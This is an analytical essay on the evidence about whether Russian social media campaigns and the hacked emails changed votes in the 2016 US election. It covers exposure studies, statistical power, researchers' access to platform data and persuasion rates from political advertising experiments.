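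Lewis and Rao think this lack of feedback helps explain why similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising. The sponsor of a troll farm gets even less feedback, since it can't see votes the way a shop sees sales. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, for which a campaign can have a larger effect relative to ordinary sales. A candidate few voters have heard of is a bit like a new product, so a study might detect a campaign's effect on that candidate but miss the same campaign's effect on a contest between two famous ones.

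Bigger databases solve only part of this problem. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, a review of the methods online advertisers use, Lewis, Rao and Reiley identify some questions they believe researchers couldn't answer even with arbitrarily large and detailed data.

### Why "no significant effect" is different from "no effect"

A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with many other effect sizes. The retailer that tested its ads on 200,000 people would usually find no significant effect and might cancel a campaign that was earning a 25% return.

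Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before they see the data. Then they test whether they can rule out an effect that large in either direction. They usually run two one-sided tests, one against the upper limit and one against the lower, and claim equivalence only if both are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

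Suppose a study with 10,000 people in each group finds no difference in how the groups voted. Its 90% interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 points, so the researchers can rule out an effect of two points but not one of 1 or 0.1 points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.1 points when the true effect is zero, they would need about 4.3 million people in each group, slightly more than they would need to detect an effect of that size.

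Psychologists often treat a tenth of a standard deviation as a tiny effect, and it may be tiny for a rating of a politician. But for vote choice in an even race, it equals five percentage points, which would move the margin by ten. A study that rules out "even a very small effect" by that standard still leaves open almost every effect that matters in an election.

A looser upper limit on the campaign's effect is enough when the winner led comfortably. If the lead was six points, researchers need only rule out an average shift of more than two points in vote share, because a two-point shift changes the margin by four points.

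### What each kind of study can show

Researchers use several designs to get around these obstacles, and each gives up something different.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey linked to feeds | Who could have seen a real campaign's posts, and whether their views changed differently from other people's | Whether the posts caused the difference |
| Randomised experiment | The average effect of seeing the posts on the people in the study | Whether a real campaign had the same effect on other people |
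| Natural experiment | The effect on real votes where an accident decided who received the messages | The effect of campaigns where no such accident occurred |
| Correlation between online activity and results | Whether the activity helps to predict votes | Why the two go together |
| Simulation | What would follow if people behaved as the model assumes | Whether people do behave that way |

Surveys linked to respondents' social media feeds are the most direct way to study real campaigns. Gregory Eady and colleagues used one to study the Russian campaign of 2016. Because campaign posts are targeted rather than assigned at random, people who see them may already differ from those who don't. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, and platforms can run very large ones, as Meta did with academics around the 2020 US election. But researchers can't randomise a covert campaign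 that has already ended, and few ethics boards would let them deceive voters in a live one.

A natural experiment can avoid both problems. If hills block a television signal from some villages but not from their neighbours, for instance, researchers can compare how the villages voted after years of real broadcasts. Social networks rarely have such clear boundaries, and the number of places limits the precision. Suppose 200 districts received a campaign and 200 similar ones didn't, and changes in vote share typically vary between districts by three points for other reasons. The study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the campaign's effect only if that effect was 0.84 points or more, however many people lived in each district.

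Correlations can look much more impressive than any of these. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, analysed more than 500 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. They classified users as left or right by the news outlets they shared, then compared each state's ratio of left to right users with Joe Biden's margin over Trump. The correlation was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. A more detailed model, based on seven patterns of who retweeted which kind of outlet, gave the correct winner in 47 of the 50 states.

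This prediction does not show that Twitter affected the vote. States with more Democrats have more Democratic voters and more Democratic Twitter users, so the two would rise together even if no tweet had changed a vote. Li and colleagues describe the link as correlational. They also note that Twitter users may not represent the electorate and that only a small subset gave a location. The sample leaned so far left that the ratio that best separated Biden's states from Trump's was nearly three left-side users for every right-side one.

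The model's 47 correct predictions out of 50 are also only two more than anyone would have got by guessing that every state would vote as it had in 2016. When Li and colleagues tested their method on states left out of the fitting, it explained about 45% of the variation in margins, compared with 83% for the final model on the states used to fit it. The three states the model got wrong, Michigan, Nevada and Arizona, all had margins below three points, so they are the kind of state where a small campaign could matter.

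Li and colleagues found a pattern that is easy to mistake for cause and effect. States where left-leaning users retweeted more extreme-right media tended to have larger Democratic margins, while states where they retweeted more of the milder right-wing media tended to have larger Republican ones. The researchers point out that this fits a theory that people move towards views fairly close to their own and away from distant ones. That theory may explain the pattern, but differences between the 38 states used to fit the model are far too little evidence to conclude that Democrats should send extreme-right articles to their own supporters.

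In a simulation, a researcher can at least vary the cause by adding bots to a model network, then run it again and see what changes. But someone has to decide beforehand how the simulated users react, and Ren and colleagues warn that the conclusions depend on those assumptions and are hard to calibrate against real data. Their own system learns from actual Weibo posts, but to test whether it identified causes, they had to rely mainly on partly artificial data into which they had built the right answer.

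### Who gets to see the data

Platforms have much of what outside researchers lack, including records of what each user saw and enough users for an experiment on 7.8 million people, but they have become less willing to share it. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its application programming interface (API), which lets researchers collect posts automatically. Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on access to social media data. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers when they study misinformation and other online harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

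Some companies would rather test researchers' hypotheses themselves. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) heard this proposal in meetings with platforms and object, in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, that it leaves the company in control. They cite the Meta collaboration on the 2020 election, where the published research didn't reveal that the company had temporarily changed its algorithm.

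The European Union has tried to make researchers' access to platform data a legal right. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population must assess "systemic risks", which include harm to electoral processes, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40 of the Act requires these platforms to give data to qualified researchers who study those risks. Researchers apply to the company for posts and other information that anyone can see on the platform (Article 40(12)), and to a national regulator for internal data, such as records of what users saw (Article 40(4)).

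The rule on public data has applied since 2023, but X made little effort to follow it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and told the European Commission that three part-time employees handled them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It also ruled that X can't use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from collecting public posts with their own software. Under the same decision, a platform can't reject researchers who study influence operations across several countries merely because some of the elections are outside the EU.

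Internal data would be more useful for measuring a campaign's effects, because they could show who actually saw its posts rather than who might have seen them. Researchers have been able to apply for them since late October 2025. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied on the first day for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, including content that users had reported and records of how people reshared videos outside the platform. *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application the following February because it failed five of seven criteria. For example, the team hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time periods it asked for. It also hadn't proved that its members were eligible researchers, because it had sent documents in a language that the regulator doesn't officially use.

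Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had written something like a grant proposal, but Article 40(4) calls for a legal application that can survive a challenge in court. That takes lawyers and security specialists, as well as money that many researchers don't have. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to complete the application for data.

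By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They still hadn't approved any by mid-September, according to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

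## Who saw the Russian campaign of 2016, and did it change votes?

The Russian campaign of 2016 is a rare case in which outsiders got useful data. Twitter identified thousands of accounts run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA) and released their posts, so researchers could work out whose feeds the posts had appeared in.

According to special counsel Robert Mueller's report, quoted in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023), the Internet Research Agency (IRA) sent employees to the United States in mid-2014 to gather intelligence and later used social media accounts and interest groups to sow discord. By July 2016 it had more than 80 employees working on the American operation, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). These employees posed as Americans of the left and the right,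 stoked racial divisions, alleged voter fraud, organised rallies and tried to discourage minorities from voting. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that their activity almost invariably supported Donald Trump.

Most of the posts weren't about the election. Twitter (2018) counted 175,993 tweets from 3,841 IRA accounts in the period it investigated and classed about 8.4% (roughly 14,800) as election-related. That doesn't contradict the committee, because an account can build a following with posts about refugees or police shootings and mention a candidate only occasionally.

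### What the platforms counted

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the campaign's content over two years. Fortune (2017) reported that about 20 million Americans may have seen Russian-backed content on Instagram. Twitter counted 288 million views between 1 September and 15 November 2016.

The Facebook and Twitter totals measure different things. A user who scrolled past fifty of the agency's posts counts as fifty views but only one person. Gregory Eady and colleagues, whose 2023 study in *Nature Communications* is the most direct test of the campaign's effect, found at least one IRA post over eight months in the feeds of 63% of the Twitter users they surveyed. Applying that share to about 51 million adult American users, they estimated that 32 million people had at least one such post in their feeds.

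These totals don't measure how many posts a typical person received, whether that person read them, or whom they already supported. They also leave out people who saw the posts elsewhere, such as readers of news articles who might never have opened Twitter. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) searched 33 major news outlets and found that 32 had embedded IRA tweets in at least one story, for a total of 116 articles.

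### A few users received most of the posts

Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in April 2016, just before the election, and afterwards, when it asked whether and how they had voted. The researchers then collected the posts that the accounts these people followed had made in the eight months before election day, about 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for accounts on Twitter's lists. The study therefore measures exposure by the posts these people could have seen.

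1% of the respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. The study's totals imply that the top 1%, about 15 people, had well over 100 Russian posts a day in their feeds. The 90% of respondents who received the fewest averaged about ten each over the eight months.

Most of the Russian posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary users, not through Russian accounts they followed. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received no Russian posts in any given week of that month.

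The people who received the Russian posts were mostly on Trump's side already. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (Badawy, Addawood and colleagues, 2018) found a similar imbalance among users who retweeted the posts. In its collection of 13 million tweets from 2016, conservatives who retweeted the Russian trolls produced about eight times as many tweets as liberals who did.

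Fake news had an equally narrow audience. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records and looked for links to websites that imitate news outlets but lack their editorial standards. These sites weren't necessarily Russian, so the study is evidence about how such material spreads, not about the IRA. One per cent of the users received 80% of the links. Many of them posted so much that the researchers suspected software was partly running their accounts, so some of the links may have had no human reader.

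Grinberg and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much possible exposure overstates what people see. Leaving out the heaviest users, the average person had 204 fake-news links in their feed in the last month of the campaign. The researchers assumed, using a figure from elsewhere, that people see about 5% of what enters their feeds, so the average person would have seen about ten of those links. At the same rate, nine in ten of Eady's respondents would have seen an average of half a Russian post each in eight months.

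Concentrated exposure makes it much harder for a campaign to switch enough votes to decide an election, but doesn't rule it out, because 38,875 switchers in the right places would have been enough in 2016. About 21% of American adults used Twitter that year. If the same was true of the 13.9 million people who voted in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, about 2.9 million of them were on Twitter, and the most heavily exposed 1% numbered about 29,000. Even if the posts had switched all of them from Clinton to Trump, that would have been too few. The top 10% numbered about 290,000, so more than one in eight of them would have had to switch, and a large share of that group had never been likely to vote for Clinton.

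### Did exposed users change their votes?

Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with their vote in November, then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Trump. Comparing each person's choices at two dates largely removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a lifelong attachment to a party.

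The researchers' statistical model predicted 0.18 percentage points fewer votes for Trump with the respondents' real feeds than if none of them had received any Russian posts. The 90% interval for this difference ran from −1.15 to +0.78 points. Two other measures, one based on how respondents ranked the candidates just before the election and one that also counted people who abstained or chose a minor party, both gave −0.4. The researchers also found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and opinions on issues or perceptions of polarisation. For all but one of 18 such measures, equivalence tests ruled out an association larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

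An interval of about one point either way is surprisingly narrow for 1,496 people. A plain comparison of two groups of 750 would have an interval about four times as wide. One reason is that few people switch between the two main candidates during a campaign, so there is less random variation to hide an effect. Another is that the figure is an average over the whole sample, most of whom received almost none of the campaign's posts. The study is much less informative about the effect of receiving a hundred of these posts a day, because only about 15 people in the sample did.

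Respondents' starting preferences could also have distorted the result. Those who already preferred Trump in April could stay with him or leave him, but couldn't move further towards him. They received most of the posts, which could make the posts look ineffective or even counterproductive. Eady and colleagues partly addressed this with a second model that accounted for each person's preference in April, and the results were much the same. But they don't claim to have measured cause and effect. Something else could have pushed heavily exposed people towards Clinton during those months and hidden a real effect of the posts.

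### The comparison with Wisconsin

Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with the result in Wisconsin, where they put Trump's lead at 0.77 points. They report that the predicted change in his vote was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations. Readers could easily conclude that the campaign was too weak to flip even the closest state.

This comparison has several problems, the smallest being that the numbers don't quite match. The paper gives the top of its 90% interval, the value that 95% of simulations fall below, as 0.78, which is slightly above Wisconsin's margin. In the official counts, Trump led by 0.22% of votes cast in Michigan, 0.72% in Pennsylvania and 0.76% in Wisconsin, so the paper is also wrong to call Wisconsin the closest of his victories and to say Clinton would have needed other states with larger margins. Wisconsin is still the right test, because Clinton needed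 all three states and it was the hardest to win back in percentage terms.

A more serious problem is that the estimate is a change in Trump's share of the vote, while 0.77 is a margin, in which each switcher counts twice. A shift of only 0.38 points in vote share, well inside the interval, would therefore have been enough in Wisconsin. If the simulated values follow a bell curve, about one in six is above 0.38, compared with one in twenty above the threshold the researchers used. On this reading, their study falls far short of ruling out a decisive effect.

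But the estimate applies only to Twitter users. If 21% of voters used Twitter and the campaign had no effect on anyone else, a shift of 0.78 points among users is a shift of 0.16 points in the whole electorate:

**largest shift in margin = 0.78 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.33 points**

The next table applies this upper limit to the three states.

| State | Trump's margin in votes | Change in margin at the upper limit |
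|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | about 15,700 |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | about 20,200 |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | about 9,700 |

Doubling the effect and then counting only a fifth of voters leaves a limit less than half as large as the one the researchers compared with Wisconsin. At that limit, the Twitter campaign could have decided Michigan, but Trump would have become president without Michigan. To produce his whole lead in Wisconsin, the Twitter campaign would have had to move the average Twitter user there by 1.8 points, more than twice the top of the interval. With the central estimate, the same formula gives a shift in the margin of 0.08 points towards Clinton, which is indistinguishable from zero.

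So the researchers' conclusion survives, although their own comparison doesn't support it very well. It depends on some assumptions:

- **Voters used Twitter about as much as other adults.** This matters less than one might expect. Even at the upper limit, nearly half of Wisconsin's voters would have had to be Twitter users.
- **Wisconsin was typical.** If the agency had concentrated on swing states, a national average would understate its effect there. Badawy and colleagues found that Twitter activity around the trolls mostly followed the size of each state's population, with a few exceptions.
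- **The effect stayed on Twitter.** If users passed it on to friends and relatives who weren't on the network, the total effect would have to be at least 2.3 times the direct one to reach Wisconsin's margin.
- **The estimate is roughly unbiased.** This is the weakest of the four, because the interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from chance.

The doubling also assumes that every voter who shifted went from Clinton to Trump. If some stayed home or voted for Jill Stein instead, the limit is too high.

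### People who dealt with the trolls directly

Perhaps trolls' posts affect only people who engage with them, such as by arguing with a troll or sharing its tweets. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. For a different experiment, they had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter later gave them the identities of the IRA's accounts, so they could see who had come into contact with one between the two surveys. Contact included liking or retweeting a troll's tweets, following a troll, and following somebody who mentioned one.

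The study found no significant association between contact with the trolls and any of the six outcomes it measured. Four came from the surveys: how warmly people rated the opposing party, how much they minded mixing with its members, where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative, and their views on a list of issues. The other two were the number of political accounts people followed and the share of those accounts that belonged to their own side.

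The main comparison, however, included only 44 people with new contact, against 1,106 without. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.43 standard deviations. On a 0-to-100 rating with a standard deviation of 20, that is nearly nine points, a very large change for a month of occasional contact with strangers, so the study was unlikely to detect a realistic effect. Because a month is short, Bail and colleagues also ran a second analysis over roughly two years, with 213 people who had contact. They again detected no effect, but they could measure only change on the liberal-to-conservative scale, and a comparison of that size would still miss most effects below about a fifth of a standard deviation.

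The study also had no data on voting, and Twitter had already suspended many of the agency's accounts by late 2017, so it provides little evidence about the election. It provides better evidence about who came into contact with the trolls. The best predictor of contact was following mostly political accounts from one's own side, and the next best was an interest in politics. Among people who had any contact, this contact made up 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. These findings suggest the audience had already made up its mind, which is consistent with what Eady and colleagues found for 2016.

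### Did troll activity move the polls?

The most striking evidence on the other side is *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, 2019). The study used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each week's value of several series from the earlier values of all of them. If retweets help to predict next week's polls, but polls don't help to predict next week's retweets, the retweets might be causing the changes in the polls. The study found this pattern for Trump. An extra 25,000 retweets a week predicted a rise of about one percentage point in his support a week later.

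If that relationship were causal, the campaign could easily have decided the election. One percentage point of the national vote was about 1.4 million voters, or 55 for every retweet.

The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn't demonstrably push Trump's poll numbers higher* (2019) raised several objections to Ruck's study. Trump's highest poll figure and the trolls' most successful week both came in mid-July 2016, around the Republican convention. The researchers seem to have averaged every poll collected by the website FiveThirtyEight, which gave a lot of weight to one that consistently overstated Trump's support. In late 2015 his numbers were about as high as in that July week, although hardly anyone was retweeting the trolls. The Post also noted that retweets accounted for only 27% of the variation in his support. That objection is weaker, since Ruck's case depends on whether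 retweets or poll numbers moved first, not on how closely they match.

The timing can't rule out a common cause. Reason (2019) noted that Trump was winning over Republicans as the election approached, which would raise both his poll numbers and the audience for anything that praised him. People retweet within hours of an event, whereas a poll takes days to conduct and publish. A good week for Trump would therefore appear first in the retweets and then in the polls, even if no troll had changed anyone's mind.

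Ruck's figure is also very hard to reconcile with the survey. The security firm Symantec, cited by the Post, counted fewer than 120,000 tweets and retweets of IRA material in October 2016, or about 27,000 a week. By Ruck's ratio, that traffic would have gained Trump about a point nationally. Unless the effect spread far beyond Twitter, Twitter users would have had to shift toward him by nearly five points on average to produce that gain, but the top of Eady's interval is 0.78.

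Almond and colleagues avoided the common-cause problem more cleverly, by comparing Russian holidays with other days. Trolls take public holidays, and Russian ones such as Victory Day on 9 May mean little to American voters. The agency's tweeting fell by about 35% on those days. If the trolls were helping Trump, his chances should have dipped slightly. Across 15 holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Republicans' implied chance of winning on the betting market PredictIt was about 0.9 percentage points lower than usual, and the Democrats' was higher by about as much. American holidays had no such effect.

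This design has an advantage over the survey because the dip could reflect the whole campaign and not only the part on Twitter, since the IRA's staff presumably posted less on Facebook and Instagram on those days too. But a small shift in vote share can change the chance of winning much more. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for an even race, 0.9 points of winning probability corresponds to a change of only 0.11 points in the expected margin.

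Still, the study measured betting odds, not votes. Many of the holidays fell in 2015, before either party had a nominee, and a day with fewer posts from St Petersburg seems unlikely to have cost Trump votes a year later. If the missing posts had changed how people planned to vote, the odds should have stayed lower for a while, but they were lowest on the holiday itself. The brief dip looks more like a change in mood among people who trade on the day's news. With only fifteen holidays, the result could also be a coincidence, even though it is statistically significant, and the researchers found no detectable effect on early odds for the 2020 election. The study is a reason to keep the question open, but it can't be used to estimate how many votes changed.

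### The hacked emails

In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made the fullest case that Russia changed the result. She thinks the trolls contributed, but much of her argument concerns a separate operation in which Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published them. Reporters wrote about the emails for weeks, and moderators used them for questions in the debates. Jamieson thinks this made the news less favourable to Clinton while some voters were still deciding, and that because the result was narrow, the interference was probably, though not certainly, decisive.

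The argument that the leaked emails had influence avoids most of the problems with the same argument about the trolls. The emails reached people through news organisations that they already followed, including people who weren't strong Republicans. In Eady's data, people's feeds contained 25 times as many posts from national media as from the IRA, so a slight change in what the media covered could matter more than everything the trolls wrote. The Washington Post is sceptical about the trolls' influence but considers it clear that the leaks had some, although it admits that the size of the effect is hard to measure.

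Eady's study can't test whether the leaks changed votes. Respondents who received no Russian posts watched the same debates and read the same headlines as everyone else, so the leaks could have affected both groups, and comparing them wouldn't show it.

It is also very hard to show that the leaks did change votes, because no group of American voters happened to miss the coverage and could serve as a comparison. WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails on 7 October 2016, the day a recording emerged of Trump boasting about groping women. Three weeks later the director of the FBI, James Comey, announced that the bureau was examining more emails connected with Clinton's private server, a different matter that many voters may have confused with the leaks. Polls can show that Clinton's support fell during those weeks, but they can't separate the effects of these events. Coverage of the leaks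 also displaced other stories, and nobody knows whether those would have been better for her.

Jamieson's strongest evidence concerns stolen material and press coverage more than social networks. Even if she is right, it would show that a small team of hackers can matter when a country's press distributes what they steal, but not that fake accounts can persuade voters.

### What nobody has measured

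The largest gap in the evidence is Facebook, which in 2016 had roughly 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter. That would be nearly three-quarters of adults. Twitter's small audience limited how many votes the IRA's posts there could change, and Facebook's larger audience removes most of that limit. If the posts had moved the average Facebook user 0.52 points toward Trump, they would have accounted for his whole margin in Wisconsin. Eady's interval includes an effect of that size among Twitter users, but it would have been too small to change the result in that state.

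There is no particular reason to believe that the effect on Facebook was so large, and what is known about the advertisements suggests it was smaller. According to the Post, only about 1,000 people saw the ads that the Russians aimed at Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the last five weeks. But the agency also ran pages and published unpaid posts, and neither Eady's team nor Bail's had the feeds of Facebook or Instagram users. Eady's team analysed Twitter posts but didn't examine the effects of the images and videos that people shared there. US intelligence agencies declined to assess the effect on the result.

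Attempts to keep Black voters at home are a separate gap in the evidence. Bail and colleagues cite research suggesting that the IRA tried to do this by spreading negative messages about Clinton. The Post found that the IRA's most retweeted tweet before the election, with 97,498 retweets, came from a troll posing as a liberal Black woman. The tweet seems to have been about race, not the election, but a troll with such a large following could have told readers that neither candidate deserved their vote.

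Eady's broadest measure counts Clinton supporters who abstained and shows no gain for Trump, but it is an average over all respondents. The sample roughly mirrored the adult population, so it probably contained fewer than 200 Black Americans, and the study's main results include no separate estimate for them. If the posts had discouraged one in fifty of them from voting, that would be about four people in the survey, far too few to detect.

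Trump won Michigan by about 10,700 votes, so about that many Clinton supporters staying at home could have decided the state. Black turnout fell across the country in 2016, but it had been unusually high while Barack Obama was on the ballot, so a fall was likely with or without the IRA. Researchers could test whether the IRA's posts contributed by checking whether Black users who received them voted less often than similar users who didn't. This would require matching enough accounts to turnout records. Grinberg and colleagues had already matched thousands of Twitter accounts to registered voters, and Bail and colleagues suggest linking their own data to voter files.

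## How much does a political message on social media move a voter?

Exposure to the Russian posts of 2016 wasn't random, but researchers have run dozens of randomised experiments with ordinary political messages. The results help estimate the most uncertain part of the margin formula, the share of people reached who switch sides.

### The persuasion rate

A leaflet can look weaker than it is if half the recipients never get it, or if most of them already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, correct for both problems by using the persuasion rate. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and wouldn't have done what it asks anyway:

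**persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) ÷ (1 − y0)**

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, and eT and eC are the shares who receive it. The last term, y0, is the share who would have done what the message asks without it. Researchers often don't know y0, so they use yC instead.

Suppose a campaign aims posts at a random half of a town's voters. 40% of that half see the posts, and nobody in the other half does. The campaign's candidate gets 50.4% of the vote in the targeted half and 50% in the other. Dividing the 0.4-point difference by the 40% who saw the posts gives an effect of one percentage point among those people. Half of them would have voted for the candidate anyway, so the posts won over one point out of a possible 50, a persuasion rate of 2%.

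DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate much higher rates for news media and for personal visits. (For vote shares, they adapt the formula to allow for changes in turnout.)

| Message | Change | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News on local cable, US election of 2000 | 0.4 points more for Republicans | 11.6% |
| Independent channel NTV, Russian election of 1999 | 2.2 points more for the anti-government party | 10.2% |
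| Subscription to the Washington Post, Virginia election of 2005 | 11.2 points more for the Democrat, by voters' own account | 20.0% |
| Doorstep visits urging people to vote, New Haven, 1998 | 2.4 points higher turnout | 15.6% |

If a covert campaign reached one voter in ten in an evenly split electorate and matched Fox News's persuasion rate, it would win over about 0.6% of all voters and move the margin by more than a percentage point, enough to change the result of many elections. But television viewers choose a channel and may watch it for hours a week, for years. NTV was also the only major Russian network that didn't strongly support the government party. A post in a feed may have more in common with the postcards that researchers sent to New Haven voters, which had a persuasion rate of 1%.

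The persuasion rates may be too high. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people whom a message causes to act. The newspaper result is also a little odd, because voters who received the right-wing Washington Times moved towards the Democrat too, although that change wasn't statistically significant.

### Leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits

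Campaign messages persuade far fewer voters than partisan news does. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments, which test messages on voters in real elections, with nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's vote share among the people contacted by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800 (95% confidence interval: −0.29 to +0.55 points).

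For their own studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a group that sends canvassers to voters' homes. The group first recruited voters by post for online surveys on many subjects, so that the voters wouldn't connect the surveys with the visits. Canvassers then gave some voters a political pitch and others an unrelated message, and the studies compared the survey answers of people in each group who had answered the door. In the final two months before the 2016 election, the average effect was about −0.25 points, with an interval of roughly two points either way.

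Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect on candidate choice is zero. The difference between zero and 0.13 points hardly matters for a single campaign, but it does affect the odds of changing a close election. If covert posts worked as well as the average contact and reached one voter in ten, they would move the margin by 0.026 points. In the bell-curve model used earlier, that would change the winner in about one in 480 evenly matched elections, or about one in 110 if the effect were at the top of the interval.

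The average also depends heavily on one experiment with political mail, which, judging by the confidence intervals, supplies about 70% of the statistical information. Recalculated without it, the average is 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to +1.2. That is still small, but it is much weaker evidence that the effect is zero. Only two of the experiments tested online ads, and their intervals extended about four and six points on either side of the estimates.

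These experiments count against the idea that campaigns have large effects that cancel each other out. An opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group can't target those voters with a response. If the messages had large effects, the treatment group would have moved relative to the control group, whatever the other side was doing.

### What advertisements do

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) made sure people saw the message. They ran 59 experiments between March and November 2016, testing 49 presidential campaign ads with 34,000 Americans. Participants watched one or two ads, or a car insurance commercial, and then answered a survey. On average, an ad moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by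 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.7 to +2.1.

The 0.7-point effect matches the higher of the two assumptions used earlier, but it comes from people who had just watched an ad because a survey asked them to. The median expert's discount for a real YouTube ad reduces it to 0.1 points, very close to Kalla and Broockman's average. The higher assumption therefore looks generous for a brief message in a presidential race.

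A few ads may work much better than the small average effect. Coppock and colleagues found little difference between attack ads and positive ones, between swing states and other states, or between Democrats, Republicans and independents. But they estimated that the effect on voting varied between experiments by two points, so they can't rule out that some ads work several times better than average. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University news release, Coppock said that effects this small could still decide a close election.

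A single ad is a tiny part of a campaign, and one pollster compared experiments on single ads to testing the health effects of a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump in five swing states over the eight months before the 2020 election. It aimed the ads at about 2 million voters whom it considered persuadable and who mostly paid little attention to politics, but withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. For the average person in the treatment group, an ad appeared on screen 754 times.

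Average turnout fell by 0.06 percentage points, and an equivalence test ruled out a change of more than a third of a point. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. It also needs some caution because the researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans, and added the comparison by predicted support because party registration was missing for 72% of the voters.

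If these two groups all voted as the model predicted, the changes in turnout would have shifted the combined margin across five states by roughly 3,000 votes. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the $150,000 Russia reportedly spent on Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have decided the election through turnout. Their conclusion is convincing for the ads, but not for the Internet Research Agency's unpaid posts. The experiment also can't show whether Acronym's ads changed whom anyone voted for.

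Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, worked with Meta to remove all political ads from the feeds of randomly selected users for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Trump or voting.

The results rule out effects of more than about 0.7 percentage points on turnout and 2.7 points on the margin between Trump and Biden. (The article prints these limits as 0.0069 and 0.027 percentage points, but they are evidently fractions of 1, since no sample of this size could be so precise.) A shift of less than 2.7 points could have changed the winner in several states, so even this study, one of the largest of its kind, does not rule out an effect that would matter in a close race.

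The results also depend on what the ads were for and who saw them. According to Allcott and colleagues, 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. A campaign that spent its money on undecided voters might do better.

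A research brief from the Cato Institute uses the study's upper limits to estimate the cost of votes. An extra $1,000 of a party's ads produced at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched. At that rate, the highest the data allow, $2.6 million (about two months of the Internet Research Agency's budget) would have produced enough votes to equal Trump's combined margin of 77,744 in the three decisive states of 2016. The brief also cites an estimate of six votes per $1,000 for television, which would raise the cost to $13 million.

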